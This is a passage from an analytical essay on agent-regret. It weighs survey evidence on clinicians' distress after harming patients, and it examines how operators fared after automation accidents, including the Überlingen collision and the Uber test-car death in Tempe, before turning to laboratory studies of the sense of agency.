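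The samples are probably the biggest weakness. Aikawa and colleagues wrote to 18,266 addresses, mostly on the mailing lists of societies for patient safety and intensive care, and got usable answers from fewer than 5%. Clinicians with a painful memory may have been more willing to answer. Asking for the most memorable incident also makes people more likely to report a severe one, and about a third of the incidents ended in a death. Cohen and colleagues recruited 172 nurses online, all of whom already said they had been second victims. That sample is suitable for testing a translated questionnaire, but not for estimating how common the experience is.

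Memory and pride, on the other hand, may make the numbers too low. Aikawa and colleagues note that some respondents may have played down their distress and emphasised what they had learned. Nearly all these studies also survey people only once, after the event, so they can't show whether someone was already anxious or exhausted before it.

National culture may matter too, but its effect is hard to measure. *The impact of medical errors on healthcare professionals* compares matched groups in Japan and the United States. When asked about a hypothetical severe error, 95% of the Japanese group and 62% of the American group said they would feel guilty. But only 12% of the Japanese group said they had been involved in an error that killed or severely harmed a patient, compared with 73% of the Americans. Some of the difference in guilt could therefore arise because most of the Japanese group had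 to imagine such an error, while most of the Americans could remember one.

### Whether distress follows fault

If distress depended mainly on fault, clinicians who had done nothing wrong would recover quickly once they understood this. Surgery would be a good place to test that prediction. Bryan and colleagues distinguish errors, which are preventable mistakes, from complications, which are known risks of a procedure and can happen even when the surgeon does everything well. They say people often conflate the two. They estimate that 54% of surgeons feel guilty after adverse events in general, so we can't tell from this figure how many felt guilty about complications they could not have prevented.

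In 28% of the incidents in the Japanese survey, a patient was harmed without any error, and in another 19% someone made an error that did no harm. Comparing these two groups would come close to a direct test of whether blameless harm or harmless error is more distressing, but Aikawa and colleagues compared people who were involved in an incident with people who only observed one.

Their comparison is still relevant, because agent-regret is supposed to distinguish the person who acted from the bystander. Guilt was more common among those involved (52%) than among observers (40%), as were regret (42% versus 34%) and a loss of self-confidence (45% versus 29%). Those involved did not take significantly longer to recover and were not significantly more likely to be tired or lose sleep.

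This fits Williams's account only roughly. He would expect the difference in guilt and regret, but perhaps not that two in five observers would feel guilty. Some observers may have thought that they might have prevented the harm, as Williams allows that the passenger in the lorry might think. In a hospital, a colleague who watches a procedure go wrong often shares responsibility for the patient and may have been free to speak up. The people involved also include many who made errors, so some of their extra guilt was presumably ordinary guilt about those errors.

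Aikawa and colleagues also found that distress was about 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale when the patient died, suffered permanent harm or needed help to stay alive than when there was no harm. Support from colleagues was much more strongly associated with distress, which was about 0.58 points lower for each extra point of support. The outcome seems to matter, but less than one might expect. The association with support is harder to interpret, because a person who feels terrible may also rate their colleagues as less helpful.

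*Regret among primary care physicians* examines more directly whether regret depends on having been able to prevent the harm. Physicians described 29 cases in which their first diagnosis differed from the final one. A better course of action could realistically have prevented harm in only about a third of the cases, but 27 of the 29 physicians expressed deep regret. They described strong feelings, including guilt and shame, whether or not the harm had been preventable.

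This may not be evidence of agent-regret, because these physicians differ from the lorry driver in an important way. The driver killed the child, who would have lived if he had not been there. If a patient would have suffered the same harm after a correct diagnosis, the physician who got it wrong did not cause the harm. She may regret her own work, because she missed the disease, or she may wrongly believe that she could have saved the patient. Even when harm was preventable, the physician may not be at fault, since a careful doctor can miss a disease that looks like something else. The sample is very small, but the finding suggests that clinicians can feel terrible about harm they neither caused nor could have avoided.

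Psychiatrists whose patients die by suicide are in a similar position. They rarely cause the death directly, but preventing it is part of their job. *The experience and impact of patient's suicide on psychiatrists in Malaysia* asked 95 psychiatrists to rate how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 10. Half gave a rating above 5 for the time of the death, but only 17% did so in hindsight, and the median fell from 5 to 3. Those who felt more responsible were also more distressed, with a correlation of 0.6, which is strong for research of this kind.

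The correlation doesn't show whether psychiatrists were distressed because they felt responsible, or felt responsible because they were distressed and looking for a reason. Ratings of responsibility fell over time, which suggests that many had judged themselves too harshly at first. But the median did not fall to zero, so many still felt somewhat responsible after they had time to think. A single rating can't show whether they thought they were to blame, owed the family an explanation, or had simply been the last person who might have helped.

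*The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals* found that staff felt significantly more responsible after suicides than after other deaths. After other deaths, some asked whether a drug they had prescribed was the cause. Their worries after suicides were broader. One clinician, who had referred a patient for more intensive help and discussed admission to hospital, feared that this had made the patient feel hopeless. Another was convinced that things would have been different "if I had done my job properly". The first clinician may have contributed to the death by doing something sensible, which would be a case for agent-regret. The second felt guilt, because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they had failed in a duty.

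PSNet lists the severity of the error, the outcome for the patient and the clinician's perceived responsibility as likely predictors of distress. The evidence for outcome and perceived responsibility is reasonable, but there is hardly any on actual fault because few researchers record it. Blameless clinicians can clearly suffer a great deal, but nobody has measured how much of this is agent-regret rather than misplaced guilt, fear of an investigation or exhaustion. A better study would follow surgeons after complications and errors of similar severity, and ask what they believe they did as well as how they feel.

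### The nurse and the mislabelled drug

In 2025 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published "Agent-Regret in Healthcare", by Gavin Enck and Beth Condley, with a set of short replies. They think medicine has given a lot of attention to moral distress and to compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that can come from caring for people who suffer, but has overlooked agent-regret.

In one of their cases, Nurse M harms a patient by giving them a mislabeled drug. The hospital, the pharmacy or the company that stocks the dispensing machine may be at fault, but Nurse M is not. Much like the shuttle supervisor, she relied on a system that usually works, had no sign that it had failed, and took the action that caused the harm.

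Their other main case is less clear. Dr. C tries and fails to resuscitate a newborn whose chances are poor. If the baby would have died anyway, Dr. C did not kill him. Dr. C might regret failing to save the baby, or might regret what the attempt put him through in his last minutes. Nurse M's case is the better example because she can truthfully think "I gave her the drug that harmed her".

Enck and Condley follow Wojtowicz in recommending that colleagues acknowledge what the clinician did instead of playing it down. Telling Nurse M that it was an accident may still help, because it lets her know that others do not blame her, but it would be false to say that the machine did it and she had nothing to do with it.

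Ranganathan (2025), in *Agent-Regret and Moral Distress*, questions whether agent-regret differs from moral distress. The answer depends heavily on how one defines moral distress. *Moral Injury in Gaza* traces the term to Andrew Jameton, who in 1984 used it for the painful state of a health worker who must act against deeply held moral values, or who cannot act on them. For example, a nurse who believes strongly in telling patients the truth may have to hide a terminal diagnosis because the family asks her to and the hospital supports them. On this definition, moral distress is quite different from agent-regret. The nurse who hides the diagnosis knows at the time that she is doing something she thinks is wrong, whereas Nurse M thought she was giving the right drug and nobody made her do anything she objected to.

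Campbell and colleagues define moral distress much more broadly, as any negative feeling or attitude towards oneself that comes from seeing oneself as involved in a morally undesirable situation. This includes bad moral luck, in which someone does nothing wrong but still contributes to a bad result, so it would cover Nurse M. *Moral distress* objects that such a broad definition no longer describes a distinct experience that people who have been through it would recognise. The objection seems right, because widening the term to cover agent-regret doesn't show that the two experiences are the same.

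Kim, Shelton and Applewhite (2023), in *Clinician Moral Distress*, observe that clinicians describe moral distress as guilt, regret or anger, often as if these were interchangeable, although they are not all fitting in the same circumstances. They argue that agent-regret is the characteristic emotion in a range of cases that people call morally distressing. If they are right, some of the existing research on moral distress is about agent-regret.

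The difference in name has practical consequences. A nurse who must hide a diagnosis may need a new policy or the right to refuse. Nurse M's hospital should find out how the label came to be wrong, but a new policy would not change the fact that she gave the drug.

Svirsky (2025), in *The Relational Aspect of Agent-Regret*, agrees with Enck and Condley that preserving clinicians' sense of agency matters, but thinks they say too little about the people who were harmed, since there can be victims even when there are no wrongdoers. Sussman's lorry driver similarly needs to make peace with the child's family. Talking to her manager about what she did may help Nurse M, but it does nothing for the patient, who may want to hear from her.

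Other replies extend the idea or ask for better evidence. Warfield (2025), in *Agent Regret Among Patient Families and Hospital Chaplains*, applies it to relatives and chaplains. A daughter who agrees to an operation that kills her father could certainly feel agent-regret. Thiessen, Schwarze and Ubel (2025), in *How Anticipation of Agent-Regret Can Undermine Clinical Decision-Making*, discuss clinicians who make worse decisions because they expect to feel it. Van Den Hoven (2025), in *Agent-Regret in Healthcare*, welcomes the concept but asks for a more precise account based on evidence. This may be the most useful request, because the surveys provide little evidence about what clinicians regret.

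### When a fitting feeling comes with symptoms

A further complication is moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Much of the research on it concerns soldiers. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* calls it the "pathological cousin of agent regret". The paper estimates that 12% to 18% of returning US troops have moral injury, and lists guilt, shame, worthlessness and other symptoms that overlap with those of post-traumatic stress disorder.

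The comparison works better for a soldier who killed a civilian by accident or in a justified attack than for one who took part in a massacre. Soldiers who took part in a massacre may also have a moral injury, but their guilt is entirely fitting, so moral injury is a poor guide to whether someone was at fault.

| Experience | What it is about | Can it be fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-regret | A harm that one caused | Yes, even if one was not at fault |
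| Guilt | A wrong that one did | Yes, but only if there was a wrong |
| Moral distress, in Jameton's sense | Having to act against one's values, or being unable to act on them | Yes, if the conflict was real |
| Moral injury | Something one did, witnessed or failed to prevent that violates one's moral beliefs | The guilt or regret in it can be, but the lasting damage is an injury |
| Post-traumatic stress | A terrifying or horrifying event that keeps coming back | Fear can be, but flashbacks and broken sleep are symptoms |

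One person can have several of these at once. Nurse M might regret having given the drug, feel guilty about not having noticed the label, and wake up every night at the hour when it happened. Her regret is fitting, but her guilt is not. Her waking is neither fitting nor unfitting, because it isn't a view about anything.

Whether Nurse M needs treatment therefore doesn't depend on whether her feelings are reasonable. Grief after the death of a child is fitting, but a grieving father who has hardly slept for a month still needs help. Similarly, a doctor can treat Nurse M's insomnia without persuading her that she had no part in what happened. Her regret is not necessarily an illness just because it came with symptoms, so her treatment has not failed if she sleeps well again after a few weeks but still regrets giving the drug.

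Clinical language can encourage this second mistake. Aikawa and colleagues explain that researchers now prefer second victim "phenomenon" to "syndrome", to avoid presenting the reaction as a disease. Bryan and colleagues keep "syndrome" because the literature on surgeons mostly uses it, but they report the criticism that the term treats a natural response as a disease.

### The case against calling clinicians victims

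The word "victim" has caused a more heated dispute than "syndrome". In 2019 Melissa Clarkson, a biomedical informatics researcher at the University of Kentucky, and three co-authors urged readers of the *BMJ* to abandon the term "second victim". Clarkson agrees that clinicians can suffer badly after harming a patient and that they deserve help. She objects to the word because people think of victims as passive and expect someone else to put right whatever made them victims. Patient safety, however, depends on doctors and nurses taking responsibility for preventing the next injury.

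Many patients' advocates share her discomfort. Vanhaecht and colleagues report the criticism that the term can make harm to patients sound like unpreventable bad luck, and can make health workers seem to care mainly about themselves. Clarkson also notes that hospitals teach their staff to think of themselves as second victims but rarely call an injured patient the first victim. She adds that some physicians dislike the label so much that they may avoid support programmes that use it. She prefers plain descriptions such as "a nurse involved in an error".

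Vanhaecht and colleagues reply that most incidents originate in flawed organisations, over which individual health workers have little influence. If a badly designed system leads a worker to harm someone, the worker is, to that extent, a victim of that system. They included the word "also" in their definition to acknowledge that patients and families come first. They argue that supporting health workers protects patients, because a distressed clinician without support is more likely to be involved in another incident. In 2017, an international group that included patients recommended keeping the term because clinicians, managers and policy makers were increasingly using it.

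The last argument is weak, because a popular term can still be misleading. It also matters that Wu co-wrote the 2022 definition, and that the academics and health professionals behind it wrote from their own point of view and planned to discuss it with patients' groups afterwards. Their argument about flawed organisations is much stronger, and it applies very well to Nurse M, who was misled by the wrong label.

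But the word "victim" describes only what happened to Nurse M, while her agent-regret is about what she did. If her colleagues keep telling her that she is a victim too, she may conclude that they do not understand what is bothering her. Clarkson's plainer wording avoids this problem, but "involved in" applies equally to a nurse who stood by the bed and the nurse who gave the drug.

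## What have operators gone through after automation accidents?

Surveys of clinicians seldom record what a person did or whether they were at fault, but accident investigators record a good deal about both, often reconstructing a serious crash to the second. A court may then decide who was negligent, and years later the operator may describe the experience to a journalist. But finding what caused a crash doesn't establish who was to blame, and neither finding shows how the operator feels.

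Kevin Sullivan, Peter Nielsen, Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were working with automated systems when people were badly hurt. Investigators approved of what Sullivan did, and McGee admitted a mistake. How much Nielsen and Vasquez were to blame is still debatable.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Sullivan captained an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Three units on the aircraft measured flight data, including airspeed and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of these units began sending brief false readings, or spikes, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

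The flight control computers normally averaged the angle of attack from two of the units. If one of these readings differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This method handled false readings very well unless several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. That happened two minutes after the trouble started, and the computers pitched the aircraft's nose down.

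The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Sullivan, a former US Navy fighter pilot, described the flight in interviews for Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72*. Shortly before the first dive, alarms warned him that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. He could see the horizon and cross-check his instruments, so he knew it was flying normally. When the nose dropped, he pulled back on the control stick and nothing happened. He then let go, because the aircraft might have pitched up and stalled if the stick had started working again while he was pulling it. He regained control over the next few seconds.

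The pilots could not fully disengage the computers. Sullivan landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, fifty minutes after the first dive, without knowing whether the aircraft would dive again during the descent. The pilots didn't learn that the aircraft had logged ten simultaneous failures until they printed the maintenance record on the ground.

The ATSB called the crew's responses timely and appropriate. It knew of no other case in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down, in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The manufacturer's own reviews, tests and simulations had missed the flaw, so nobody could reasonably have expected Sullivan to foresee it. An Airbus spokesman told the newspaper that crews always remain in control of their aircraft, as this crew had. That overstates the crew's control, because the captain pulled on the stick during the dive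 without effect. By the time the crew could limit what happened next, most of the injured had probably hit the ceiling.

After the first dive, the pilots began resetting a flight control computer that had reported a fault, and the aircraft dived again. Sullivan connected the two events, and when the same computer failed again he told his colleague to leave it alone. The ATSB attributes both dives to the computers' response to bad data. An operator inclined to agent-regret could still dwell on the reset, much as Williams's lorry driver might dwell on having taken one road rather than another. But Sullivan describes feeling fear in those minutes, when he wondered whether he was about to die, and fury after the second dive.

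Though he was not to blame, Sullivan did feel that he had to answer to the passengers. More than an hour after landing he walked through the wrecked cabin, past parents holding bandaged children, and some of them looked at him accusingly. He told them that he didn't know what had caused the dives, but that he and his co-pilots had tried to stop the plane from diving. The inquiry cleared him completely, but the ATSB could not establish what had set off the false readings, and Sullivan told the newspaper that this still bothered him.

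Doctors diagnosed Sullivan with post-traumatic stress disorder. He took eight months off, and when he returned he was constantly alert for another loss of control and no longer enjoyed the job. According to RNZ's *Captain Kevin Sullivan* (2019), he flew for another eight years and stopped when he realised the trauma would not leave him. In a television interview, Dailymotion's *QF72*, he said he does not shirk his responsibility as a pilot and a captain. He was talking about admitting that the flight had affected him and deciding to stop flying, so he meant a captain's duty to be fit for the job, not fault for the injuries.

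The diagnosis doesn't show that he felt responsible for them either. Fuzzy Maiava, a flight attendant who had no part in flying the aircraft, also has post-traumatic stress disorder. He hit the ceiling of the rear galley, has had six operations and no paid work since, and tried to take his own life in 2012. Both men thought they were about to die, which is enough to explain the disorder even if neither believed he had hurt anyone. Both had also joined a lawsuit against Airbus and the maker of the faulty unit, so they had reason to describe the flight as something done to them.

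Sullivan's case is therefore good evidence that a faultless operator can suffer badly for years, but rather weak evidence of agent-regret. His memory of the injured children, which stayed with him for years, comes closest to agent-regret, but a passenger who had walked through the same cabin might remember them too.

### The Überlingen collision

Peter Nielsen was a controller at the Zurich centre of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. Late on 1 July 2002 he was responsible for a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. The two planes were at the same height on crossing paths and collided near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people on board died, most of them children on their way to a holiday in Spain.

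Much of the equipment that should have helped Nielsen was out of action, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU). Technicians working on the radar system had put it into a reduced mode, in which his screen no longer displayed warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. His screen did not show that the warnings were off, and he didn't know. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off, and the backup line had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to ring Zurich, but could not get through.

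Nielsen was also alone, because the other controller on the night shift had gone to rest. Controllers there had done this on quiet nights for years with management's knowledge. Nielsen had to cover two workstations with different radio frequencies, and for the last five minutes he was mostly handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

Nielsen noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems in the two cockpits, known as TCAS, issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed Nielsen, so both aircraft descended.

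Nielsen had no display showing what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but its two pilots transmitted at once while the Airbus was calling on Nielsen's other frequency. Nielsen later said he had not noticed the message. Nobody in the control room noticed an audible alarm that sounded 32 seconds before the collision. Nielsen saw the Tupolev start to descend and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice.

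Nielsen's instruction had an effect, unlike the shuttle supervisor's press of the stop button, which came too late to change anything. If he had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would have had only the TCAS advice to follow. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found that the international rules about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Nielsen was trying to prevent a collision, but he helped to cause it because his instruction conflicted with TCAS advice that he could not see.

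#### Findings about fault

BFU found that the immediate causes were that air traffic control noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advice of TCAS. It also listed systemic causes, including Skyguide's tolerance of a single controller working at night. German law forbids BFU to assign blame, because its investigations exist to prevent accidents. The press nevertheless reported the causes as blame, as in Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, and most of the public will have learned of the findings in that form.

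The strongest evidence against Nielsen, apart from the late instruction, is that the controllers were supposed to read written directives about the maintenance work and did not. This looks like culpable ignorance, which would also leave John without an excuse if he ignored the sign above the treadmill button. But the BFU also found that the directives did not explain which equipment the work would put out of use, so reading them would not have told Nielsen that he had lost his visual warnings. He may have been wrong not to read them, but that does not seem to be why he didn't know the warnings were gone.

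No court ruled on the controller's conduct, because he died before the case came to trial. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that a Swiss court ruled in 2007 on eight Skyguide employees charged with negligent homicide. The court gave three managers suspended 12-month prison sentences, fined a project leader on the maintenance work, and acquitted the other four. The judges held that a second controller on duty could have averted the collision, and that the managers knew the repairs would make the work harder.

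Some of the defendants had blamed Nielsen for not following procedures. The prosecutors replied that the accident was not solely his fault, which leaves open that he was partly at fault. The convictions do not clear him either, since several people can be negligent at once, but they make it harder to treat the late instruction as the full explanation.

#### What Nielsen said, and what happened to him

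Digital Journal reported that the controller, then suspended from work, had gone into shock. Swissinfo's *Air traffic controller admits failure of system* summarises a statement he issued through his lawyer two weeks after the collision. He said that he was part of a network of people, computers, and surveillance and communications equipment, and that the accident had happened only because this network had shortcomings. He said it was his duty and responsibility to prevent such accidents by every means he had. He also offered his sympathy and condolences to the victims' relatives.

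In his statement, Nielsen neither confessed to wrongdoing nor denied it. He counted himself among the things that failed and acknowledged the duty of his role, but did not say that he had breached it. This is roughly the position that follows from Porter and colleagues' distinctions for someone who was a cause of a disaster and did not yet know whether he was at fault. But a lawyer released the statement while investigators were still at work, so it shows what Nielsen could safely say and perhaps not all that he felt.

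Nielsen received psychological treatment and moved to other duties. On 24 February 2004 a man came to his house near Zurich and stabbed him to death in front of his wife. Swissinfo's *Murder suspect lost family in air crash* reports that he was 36 and had three children. Air traffic controllers in Zurich handled 40 per cent fewer flights the next day, partly out of consideration for the staff, and police protected some of his colleagues.

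The killer, Vitaly Kaloyev, had lost his wife and both his children in the collision. RFE/RL reports his testimony that he went to the house to demand an apology, lost control and could not remember what followed. This is a defendant's account of his own crime, and a court convicted him of intentional killing. If he did want an apology, Sussman thinks a blameless driver should offer one. But Sussman also advises putting up with the family's anger, which assumes the operator is safe while doing so, and Nielsen was not. In May, three months after Nielsen died, BFU published its account of the resting colleague, the missing warnings and the broken telephone line.

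### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

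Some of what followed was due to Uber's design. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature drawing on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, explains that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard. This gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow gently and warn the operator. Vasquez's warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

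Uber had also overridden the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. Volvo later tested the system and found that it would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 scenarios and reduced the impact speed in the other three.

Vasquez could have looked through the windscreen, whereas Sullivan could not find out what his computers were doing and Nielsen's radar had lost its warnings. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for a long time as the car approached Herzberg. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour. The police calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road, and they called the crash entirely avoidable.

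Visual Expert, which publishes analyses of human performance in accidents, disputes this, arguing that the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive an ordinary one. It also argues that the NTSB described this loss of performance well but then contradicted its own analysis by concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The objection seems strong against the figure of 42 feet, which may assume that she could react like an active driver after 19 minutes of not driving. It is weaker against the finding about her gaze, because people have more choice about where they look than about how fast they react.

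Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and the streaming service Hulu told police that a talent show had been playing on it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been monitoring a tablet that Uber had mounted in the car. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone on her knee. If they were right, she was still looking away from the road, but partly for work.

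#### Other operators who looked away

It is hard to keep paying attention to a machine that rarely needs help. People who oversee automation tend to trust it more over time and stop watching, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had traveled this route about 70 times. In 39 minutes on the road that night, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds.

Uber had made the task harder in the autumn of 2017 by removing the second operator from each car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Five days before the crash, a manager in its self-driving truck division urged executives to bring back the second operator. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing to the crash. These facts support those who see Vasquez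 as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control.

Adam Caplinger, another Uber operator, who worked in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of him still typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing. He told Wired that he felt sick in his stomach. This could not have been agent-regret, because nobody had been harmed. It was guilt, or something close to it, and he had something to feel guilty about, as a drunk driver does even after getting home safely.

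Uber fired him, and fired nine of the 18 operators it caught. Vasquez, who may have done much the same thing as some of them, faced four to eight years in prison. As with Nagel's driver who hadn't checked his brakes, it was a matter of luck whether anyone stepped into the road, but both the law and the newspapers judged fault by the result.

#### The plea and the years before it

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead of going to trial. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that once Uber put her in the car without a second person,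 a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor answered that her only job was to watch the road.

A guilty plea is a legal admission and reasonable evidence of fault, but it is poor evidence of how the operator feels. Someone facing years in prison has good reason to plead guilty in exchange for probation, whether or not she blames herself.

Her words on the night of the crash are more revealing, because she spoke before anyone had accused her. She told the emergency dispatcher that she had hit a bicyclist, and added that the person had shot out into the street. A few hours later, when an officer asked whether she was the driver, she answered, "I'm the operator." She had gone from describing the collision as something she did to describing herself as the operator of a machine that was driving, though both descriptions are accurate. She also told the police that she was sick over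 what had happened and felt awful for the victim's family, and she worried that the crash would set the whole industry back.

These remarks sound like agent-regret, but they don't prove it. Vasquez knew where she had been looking, even if the police did not yet, so she may already have felt guilty or frightened. She asked in the same conversation whether she needed a lawyer.

The investigation and the publicity caused much of what she went through afterwards. Contact with her colleagues stopped, and two months after the crash Uber laid off all its test operators in Arizona. Reporters crowded her apartment, so she lived in motels for months with her dogs, and later had to give the dogs up. She set up an alert for her own name and read insults about her appearance and about being transgender. She told friends that what they had read was untrue, but could not say more.

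Vasquez also stopped seeing the therapist who had helped her for years because she feared a court might order the therapist to testify. The clinicians Scott and colleagues interviewed had similar worries, but Vasquez faced a greater danger because a frank account of her part in the death might have become evidence against her.

People who had been nowhere near the car also felt they had played a part in the crash. An Uber analyst in Pittsburgh, who reviewed incidents that operators had flagged, wondered whether there was blood on his hands. A manager there said staff felt they had contributed to something very serious. Several of Vasquez's fellow operators, however, squarely blamed her. Many of them took pride in preventing crashes, and one who had lost his job for taking a photo at the wheel insisted that her lapse was far worse than his. If the analyst's question was reasonable, agent-regret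 can extend to people with only a distant causal role, perhaps more distant than Williams's examples suggest.

### George McGee and Tesla's Autopilot

McGee was a private motorist, not an employee with a duty to oversee a test, but he too was responsible for watching the road while Tesla's Autopilot steered and controlled the car's speed. In April 2019 he was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

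McGee could have stopped the car by looking up and braking. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He settled separately with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the fault to McGee and one third to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

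McGee's testimony is the clearest admission of fault by any of the four operators, but it also contains an excuse. He had formed a false belief about what the car would do, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged such beliefs. Krikorian crashed while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires constant supervision. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), Krikorian argues that the system works so well for so long that drivers relax, and that the data Tesla logs then often helps to put the legal responsibility on them.

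Such drivers have also faced criminal charges. Newsday reports that a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. This was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

The jury's percentages divide liability for damages, and it would be a mistake to apply them to anyone's feelings. Shares of liability must add up to 100%, so each point the jury assigns to Tesla reduces McGee's share. Regret doesn't divide this way. If McGee thinks "I killed her", the thought doesn't become less true because a company made the accident more likely. His guilt should depend on how careless he was, and the verdict may give him a reason to judge himself a little less harshly, but it gives him no reason to think he had only two thirds of a part in her death.

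### Waiting for a finding

Operators who wonder whether they were careful enough may wait a long time for an inquiry to answer that question. Sullivan waited more than three years. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and Vasquez was not sentenced until more than five years after it. Nielsen died before the BFU published its report.

An acquittal may come too late to restore a career. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes another controller in Zurich, who was licensed for both tower and approach work. After an incident that drew press attention, the controller could continue only in approach. After a later incident, management and the union agreed on a move to non-operational duties. The Swiss investigators published their report on the first incident in March 2012, and a prosecutor used it to bring charges in July 2014. The court acquitted the controller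 in April 2016, long after the change of job.

Controllers and pilots also learn from such cases that a safety investigator's report may reach a prosecutor. This affects both the operators and the evidence about their feelings. Nielsen spoke through a lawyer, Vasquez avoided talking to her friends and her therapist, Sullivan was suing a manufacturer, and McGee was giving evidence about a crash for which he had already been sued. None of them could say "it was my doing" without wondering who would use the words. An operator who doesn't say this may still think it.

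Accidents this famous can't show how common lasting distress is among people who oversee automated systems, including AI. Journalists looked for these four operators because people had died or nearly died in a new or frightening way. Sullivan's two co-pilots remained largely unknown outside Qantas, and many of the others on his flight still did not want to talk about it eight years later. An estimate would have to include operators like them and those who returned to work within a week.

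The clinicians' figures don't transfer easily either. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is seldom in danger herself, as a pilot in a diving aircraft is. She also usually knows what she did, whereas an overseer may never learn whether looking up sooner would have helped. Train drivers who hit someone on the line are probably a closer match for a blameless operator, because they can rarely stop in time and are rarely at fault. But even for them, a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress wouldn't show whether the person is haunted by what they did or by what they saw, which is the same question that Maiava's diagnosis raises about Sullivan's.

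## Does automation change how responsible operators feel?

The accidents at Überlingen and Tempe differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the automation affected the operators' feelings. In a laboratory, researchers can give many people the same task and change only how much of it a machine does. Many of these experiments measure the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In a few, researchers ask participants directly how responsible they feel when something goes wrong.

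### Control and the perception of time

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel that they caused something. Researchers also measure it indirectly, through how people perceive time. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* reports that someone who presses a key and then hears a tone judges the delay to be shorter than the delay between two tones they didn't cause. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding. If the delay seems shorter to people who feel more in control, researchers can estimate the feeling without asking about it.

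In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures to study autopilots. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular flying expertise, watched a simulated aircraft until another aircraft got in its way. In the least automated condition, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In each of the other conditions, the computer took over one more of these steps, until the participant only watched. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay.

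The more steps the computer took over, the longer participants judged the delay to be, and the lower they rated their own part in causing the manoeuvre. Three of the four conditions ended with the same button press, so the earlier steps, such as choosing the heading, must have mattered.

The experiment was small, and automation made no significant difference to the time estimates at the shortest delay. The two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84, but each participant's correlation came from only four pairs of numbers. Any two measures that change steadily across four conditions will correlate strongly.

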